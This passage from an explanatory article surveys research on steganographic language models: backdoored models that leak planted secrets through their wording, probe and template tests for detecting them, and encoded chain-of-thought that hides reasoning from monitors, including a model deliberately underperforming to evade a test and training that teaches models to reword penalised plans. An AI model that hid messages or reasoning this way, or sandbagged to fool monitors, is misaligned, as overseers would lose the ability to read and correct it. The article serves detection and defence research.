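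H(S | C) − δ − H(N | M, C)

bits of the secret. In the example with "Please" in 90% of requests, the secret has 1 bit, the wording has 0.47 bits, and δ is zero, which gives the 0.53 bits found above. If a model always leaked a 26.3-bit secret and a request could have 1,000 equally likely wordings (about 10 bits), M would have to reveal at least 16 bits.

### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem guarantees that M contains information about the secret, but not that a probe can find it. A batch in the June test had 2,000 prompts. Even if each were worded differently, the choice among them would amount to only 11 bits. The adapted models got at least 98% of the secret's bits right, so at most about 4 bits of a secret remained uncertain. If the content of the answers reveals nothing, M must then contain at least another 11 bits about the secret. Yet the probes failed on these varied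 prompts. In principle, someone could have extracted the information by trying millions of secrets with the same 2,000 prompts, but a probe trained on 1,600 answers didn't. Narrower prompts probably help mainly because the probe is trained on many similar cases, not because the variation in wording falls below the theorem's limit.

The theorems also assume that M in the base model hardly depends on the secret. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts always produce different activations, so Westphal and colleagues acknowledge some dependence but assume it is too small to detect. If it isn't, a steganographic model's M could reveal the secret without revealing more than the base model's M does, and the bank would have no gap to measure. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether there is a gap.

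Finally, nobody can separate a real model's activations neatly into M and N. A probe receives both, so a powerful enough probe could find the secret even in a model that meets the condition for perfect evasion. Westphal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their definition.

### Filling the test with one template

Westphal and colleagues restricted the wording by using the template "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and changing only the words in brackets. This could produce requests such as "Can you help me plan my wedding?" and "Can you help me fix my bicycle?"

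They started with 250 such requests in a batch of 2,000 and filled the rest with varied prompts. They then raised the number of requests in steps of 250 until the template filled the whole batch. At each step, they trained new probes on 80% of the answers and scored them on the rest, then did the same with the base model on the same mixture. They ran the whole test three times. The main text describes one template for these runs but an appendix describes three, so it isn't clear how many different sentences the result covers.

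As the template filled more of the batch, the probes found more of the secret in the adapted models. Both probes could again distinguish all five models from their base models. A probe can only be expected to find a secret that the model is using, and the models still leaked complete secrets in 52% to 77% of their answers to the uniform requests, only slightly less than before.

But prompts can also be too uniform. As mentioned earlier, when only the secret varied between prompts, probes could recover much of it even from base models. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same with PINs. In an ordinary Qwen3-8B, linear probes predicted the first digit of PINs they hadn't seen in training with 97.8% accuracy and averaged about 80% over all four digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The same probes scored 4.2% when the prompt contained no PIN.

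If the base model already scores close to the maximum, a steganographic model can't score much higher. The best test prompts are therefore uniform enough to expose an adapted model but varied enough to keep the base model's score low. The template met both conditions for these five models. For another model, a bank would have to try several mixtures, as Westphal and colleagues did.

### Less noise could also explain the result

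The restored detection agrees with the theory, but it doesn't prove that the models had been mixing the secret with the wording. Any change in a prompt also moves the activations for reasons unrelated to a secret, and this noise makes detection harder. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a single typo rotated the activations at the affected token by 43° to 56°, although the effect faded quickly over the next ten tokens. About three typos per message reduced a probe's detection rate for malicious prompts from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Completely different prompts had a more lasting effect, with the activations for two such prompts differing by about 35° on average at the end of the user's message.

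A simple model shows how less noise could widen the gap. Suppose that a secret affects the activations with strength a, that unrelated variation has strength v, and that a probe's score is

a / √(a² + v²).

Let a be 1 for the steganographic model and 0.3 for the base model. With v = 10, the scores are 0.10 and 0.03, a difference that random fluctuations could easily hide. With v = 1, the scores are 0.71 and 0.29, so the uniform prompts expose the steganographic model even though it never combined the secret with the wording.

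Running the same test on the five models as they were before adaptation would help to separate the two explanations. If their lead over the base models grew just as much, lower noise would probably be enough to explain the result. The explanation may matter even to a bank that only needs the test to work, because if the theory is right, a future model might combine the secret with something other than the wording, such as the topic, which the template doesn't fix.

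### If the attacker expects the template

All five models hid a 32-bit secret with the same type of code, using one bit per token. Westphal and colleagues say they haven't shown that either the evasion or the recovery works more generally. A code that depended on which facts an answer mentions might leave different traces, and one that spread a secret over many answers might leave fainter ones. The method also still requires planting secrets in a form and position that activate the channel, and a uniform template doesn't help with that.

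The attacker had trained the adapted models against probes but not against the template. Dimgba and Williams point out that tests against fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers adjust. The second theorem offers some protection, since it holds however the attacker trained the model. But it applies only while the model is leaking, so a model that recognised the test and gave ordinary answers would pass.

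The bank can make that harder by keeping its templates secret and taking them from its real requests, many of which probably follow a pattern such as "Summarise the contract with [CLIENT]". If the bank plants invented secrets in these requests, in the same form and position as real ones, a model that stays silent to pass the test would also have to stay silent during much of its normal use, so the attacker would gain little from it.

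This doesn't rule out a channel that activates only on a special trigger. In October 2026, researchers proved under cryptographic assumptions that some hidden behaviour resists discovery even by someone with full access to the weights, according to Schneier's *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (2026). A bank that tests only its routine requests would miss such behaviour, and an attacker who can email the bank may be able to supply the trigger.

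## February to December 2026: detecting a code by what it lets its reader do

Someone chose the code for every steganographic model described so far, but a code can also develop without anyone designing it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or the reasoning, before they answer. Developers often have another model monitor this text for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to describe the same plan in other words.

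McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, produced such a substitution with reinforcement learning. They penalised models for using certain strings in reasoning that the models needed for their task. The models replaced the strings and kept solving the task in the same way. When the penalised strings belonged to a broader class, the models also replaced members of the class that had never appeared in training.

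*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (April 2025) describes three conditions that together might lead training to reward a code like this: the task has a loophole, a monitor penalises any plan to exploit it, and the loophole is too complicated to exploit without written reasoning. In the paper's experiment, a small model learned to encode its reasoning on a simple task, but only with difficulty.

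Developers can create part of this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic let the reward depend on about 8% of the reasoning texts when it trained Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. This gives Anthropic a reason to check whether the models developed a code, though it doesn't show that they did.

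### Hiding a calculation is harder than hiding a message

A steganographic model like TrojanStego only has to copy a secret from its prompt, but a model that hides its reasoning also has to calculate with the hidden content. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses the term "steganographic reasoning" only for working on one topic in a text that appears to be about another. The models of McCarthy and colleagues don't meet this definition, because their reasoning remained legible.

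Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary question and record a second task's intermediate results in the formatting of the answer. In one version, the second task was to track whether a running total was even or odd. In another, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to hide them. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate them, it got 69% right after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. The first value was correct, but from the third onwards the model did little better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think such models work out the first few values internally and write them down, without using the hidden text to continue the calculation.

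The result changed when the ordinary question left more room for arbitrary choices. In the knapsack problem, a model tries several ways of packing items into a bag, and each item it packs or leaves out can stand for one bit. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked 24 steps this way and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models failed. In another test, the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B learned to use a hiding scheme from its prompt even though training rewarded only the final answer.

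Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Possible explanations are that it is hard to learn, that current training puts little pressure on models' reasoning, and that models have too little control over their reasoning.

### Two readers of the same text

A defender looking for such a code has less to work with than the bank, which has a base model and can plant invented secrets. Reasoning has no fixed innocent form, because it varies with the model and training method. To collect innocent examples, the defender would already have to know which texts contain a code. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, sometimes used words so oddly that researchers couldn't tell whether it was encoding anything. Planting a secret doesn't help either, because the model works out the hidden content itself.

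Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore look at what a text lets its readers do. They give the same text to reader A, who may know the code, and to reader B, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. When the text is reasoning that the suspect model wrote for its own use, reader A is that model. Both readers attempt a task with and without the text, and they must answer immediately so that they can't substitute their own reasoning for it.

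The gain for each reader is

G = U(task with text) − U(task alone),

where U is the best average score the reader can achieve, such as its share of correct answers. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains,

Δ = G_A − G_B,

and dividing it by reader A's gain gives the normalised gap,

Δ / G_A = 1 − G_B / G_A.

The normalised gap is the share of the text's usefulness that reader B can't access. It is 0 if both readers benefit equally and 1 if only reader A benefits.

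This measure doesn't require a reference distribution. In principle it also works on schemes with zero divergence, because their texts still help a reader who has the key. The size of the gap depends on how much the hidden message helps with the task, not on how many bits it contains. One bit that shows a model which answer will pass a test can produce a large gap, while a long message irrelevant to the task produces none.

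### The coin-flip experiment

To check the measure on known codes, Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another used four code words, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third learned the task without any code. Each model then read the others' reasoning.

When the four-word model read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. The same texts raised the accuracy of the two-word model by 0.37. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is

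1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29.

The table shows this result and two others. The gains marked "about" follow from the other figures in the row.

| Code in the text | Code words reader B knows | Reader A's gain | Reader B's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Four words | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two words | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |

Reader B is missing two code words in both the first and last rows, but the gaps are very different. A reader who already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can probably guess what "East" and "West" mean from the context. Anwar and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure how much a reader understands and can't infer it from the number of unknown words.

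Some of the gap may also come from differences in ability. The model without a code gained only 0.35 from its own plain reasoning. If it could gain no more than that from any text, the difference in ability alone would produce a normalised gap of 1 − 0.35/0.52, or about 0.33. Most of the 0.92 would still have to come from the code. In the first row, ability accounts for very little of the gap, because the two-word model gained 0.50 from its own reasoning.

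### Choosing the second reader and the task

Anwar and colleagues also tested a weaker reader B. They took Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning on school mathematics and other questions and encoded a growing share of the words with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Reader A always saw the original. When reader B was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them encoded. But with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B as reader B, the gap was negative when few words were encoded.

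The smaller model had more to gain because it did worse without the text. Suppose the text raises reader A's accuracy from 80% to 95% and reader B's from 40% to 70%. Reader B gains twice as much, so the normalised gap is 1 − 30/15 = −1, although reader A still gives far more correct answers. A code that reader B couldn't follow would have to help reader A a lot to outweigh reader B's larger gain.

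A weak reader B can also cause a false alarm by failing to follow an argument that is merely difficult. This matters in practice because the models a developer trusts most may well be older and weaker than the one under suspicion. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several second readers of different abilities. If the gap persists even with very capable readers, a hidden code becomes more likely.

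Factors other than general ability also matter. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor activated by a secret input. The readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, and it was smaller with a GPT-4.1 model as reader B than with a newer GPT-5 model. Models from the same family may be similar in ways that help them read each other's codes. GPT-5's stricter safeguards are another possible explanation.

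The result also depends on the question the readers answer. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so a reader could still use the numbers in an encoded solution to get the right answer, and the gap stayed near zero. But when the task was to detect remarks showing that the writer knew it was being tested, the gap rose sharply, because those remarks were in words. A defender who asks only about the answer would miss the hidden remarks. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks that cover the main dangers.

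A suspect model may also defeat the comparison by deliberately underperforming when it reads its own text, which would reduce reader A's gain and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than failing an ordinary test on purpose, because a model that completely ignored its own reasoning would attract attention. To avoid detection, it would have to match the performance of reader B, whose identity the defender can keep secret.

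Giving reader B more time can help it break a simple code. When Anwar and colleagues made it think longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" texts by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning, it worked out the meaning of the code words more often, and the gap shrank. They also trained a small model to rewrite the four-word texts so that reader B could use them and reader A's answers stayed the same. This in effect translated the message, which ordinary paraphrasing may destroy, and nearly eliminated the gap.

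Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to prevent the problem by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The training needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become harder to follow, one of them after training against a monitor. But an encrypted text contains as much information as the original, so rewarding informative reasoning doesn't by itself rule out a private code.

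### A bias that anyone could read

Hidden influence doesn't always produce a gap. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. Training also penalised mentions of nationality, so the model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time, whereas an honest comparison of income and expenses would have matched only 70%.

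The trained model was reader A and its base model was reader B. Both saw the application without the nationality, and with the summary each predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. The trained model's gain was 0.11 and the normalised gap was −1, so the base model's gain must have been about 0.22. The trained model gained less because it started from a higher score. Anyone can recognise a negative tone, so by this definition the summaries weren't steganographic, even though they carried a bias that the model never stated.

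The absence of a positive gap therefore doesn't prove that a model treats people fairly. It also doesn't fully rule out a private code, because the trained model started with a higher score. If such a code had raised the model's accuracy to 95%, the gain would have been 0.18, still less than the base model's 0.22. Comparing the two models' final scores as well as their gains would reveal the difference. In an earlier study of the same task, a model moved from openly readable cues to a private code after much longer training, and that code produced a positive gap.

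The summary didn't help either reader predict the applicant's nationality, and their accuracy was 44% and 46%. Yet the trained model had put information about nationality into the summary's tone that somebody who knew the rule could have used, so a model can evidently learn to write a code without learning to read it.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning and training on it

Anthropic uses a different test that doesn't need a reader that can already decode the text. It collects reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase that reasoning. It then fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs clearly better, the exact wording may have carried something useful that paraphrasing removed.

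Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, published the method in 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on mathematics problems. The two copies scored almost the same. Anthropic (2026) used the test again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and training on paraphrases didn't reduce performance. Anthropic was still looking for codes in April 2026, when it included a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking" in another system card, the report it publishes on a new model's tests. Anwar and colleagues say Anthropic is the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning.

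They object that neither result of the test is easy to interpret. The two copies may perform equally well because the code survived the paraphrasing, or because the base model couldn't learn it from a limited number of examples, in which case a code useful to the original model would help neither copy. The copies may also perform differently even if there is no code, because the paraphraser left out necessary steps or wrote in a style that is harder to learn from. Roger acknowledged that both paraphrasing and retraining make the results harder to interpret.

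Asked a similar question about the 2025 results, Roger argued that the paraphrases had changed enough wording to break at least 20% of any link between the form of the text and its meaning. The full contribution of a code would then be at most five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so a code could explain only a small part of its benefit. Roger also thought it very unlikely that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had recognised a code used by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserved it.

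The factor of five assumes that breaking 20% of a code removes at least 20% of its benefit. A code that repeats its message, as TrojanStego's does, could lose that much and still deliver the whole message. A paraphraser can also preserve a code without recognising it, for example by keeping the arguments in the same order when the code is in that order. Roger's reply is more convincing for a code in the choice of individual words, especially one that the model developed by accident, with nothing to make it robust to paraphrasing.

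The steganographic gap avoids retraining and uses the original text, so these objections don't apply to it. But it depends on a cooperative reader A and a well-matched reader B, which Anthropic's test doesn't need. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

### Looking for the ability itself

A developer could worry less about individual texts if it knew a model couldn't hide its reasoning. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 December, addresses how to detect this ability through transfer learning, in which training on one task affects how well or how quickly a model learns another. Someone who plays the piano will usually learn the organ faster than a beginner, so their speed is a clue to the earlier practice.

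In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models trained with supervised fine-tuning needed many more steps to learn steganographic reasoning than to learn to hide a supplied message. In several combinations of model and task, they didn't learn it within the training budget. A suspect model that learned an unfamiliar hiding scheme unusually fast might therefore have practised something similar before. But the scheme would have to require hidden calculation, because skill at hiding messages doesn't imply skill at hiding reasoning.

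Fast learning alone would still be ambiguous, because harmless training on formatting or on keeping track of numbers might also help a model learn such a scheme. A developer would therefore need harmless fine-tuned models for comparison, just as the bank does for its probes. A suspect model might also learn no faster than others if its own code was too different from the one in the test. Even a model that can hide its reasoning may never do so.

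### A model that leaks to an outsider

The bank's problem is different because the text is useful to somebody outside the bank. Paraphrasing and retraining would probably miss such a leak, because an account number hidden in a contract summary doesn't make the summary better. A copy trained on the originals and one trained on paraphrases should therefore summarise contracts equally well. A test for steganographic reasoning also measures the wrong ability, since a model can copy a secret into its answer without reasoning with it.

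A more basic problem with the steganographic gap is that Anwar and colleagues assume the defender can replay the text to a reader who knows the code and observe the effect soon afterwards in a safe setting. Here that reader is the attacker, whom the bank can't ask to take part in a test. The attacker may also not use a stolen account number until months later.

The bank could instead use the suspect model as reader A. It would plant an invented secret in the prompt, then remove it and ask the model to recover the secret from the answer. Doing much better than a comparable harmless model would be strong evidence of a code. But the attacker only had to train the model to write the code, and the loan experiment shows that learning to write a code doesn't guarantee being able to read it. If neither reader recovers anything, both gains and the gap between them are zero, however much the attacker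 can read.

Since the bank knows the secrets it planted, it could also train a reader on pairs of answers and secrets. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* trained its classifiers this way, and they did much worse once the code depended on a secret seed.

A suspect model that can write a code can also serve as its reader, without being prompted to decode anything. The bank can take a finished answer and compute the probability the suspect model assigns to it, once with the true invented secret in the prompt and once with a decoy. The test that changes only the secret uses the same calculation. The base model can act as reader B and score the same answer.

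In the earlier example of a standard bucket code with 96% of the probability in the right bucket, the true secret would lead by about 29 nats on average over a whole answer, so the suspect model would almost always pick it. If the base model did no better than guessing, reader A's gain would be about 0.5, reader B's about 0, and the normalised gap about 1. These are calculations for a known code, not experimental results.

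A gap alone would not prove that the model uses steganography, because a model that doesn't can also reveal a secret through its probabilities, as Qwen3-8B did with its PINs. The bank would have to run the same comparison on harmless fine-tuned models and flag the model it is testing only if its gap was clearly larger than theirs. The bank would still have to plant the secret in a form that activates the channel.
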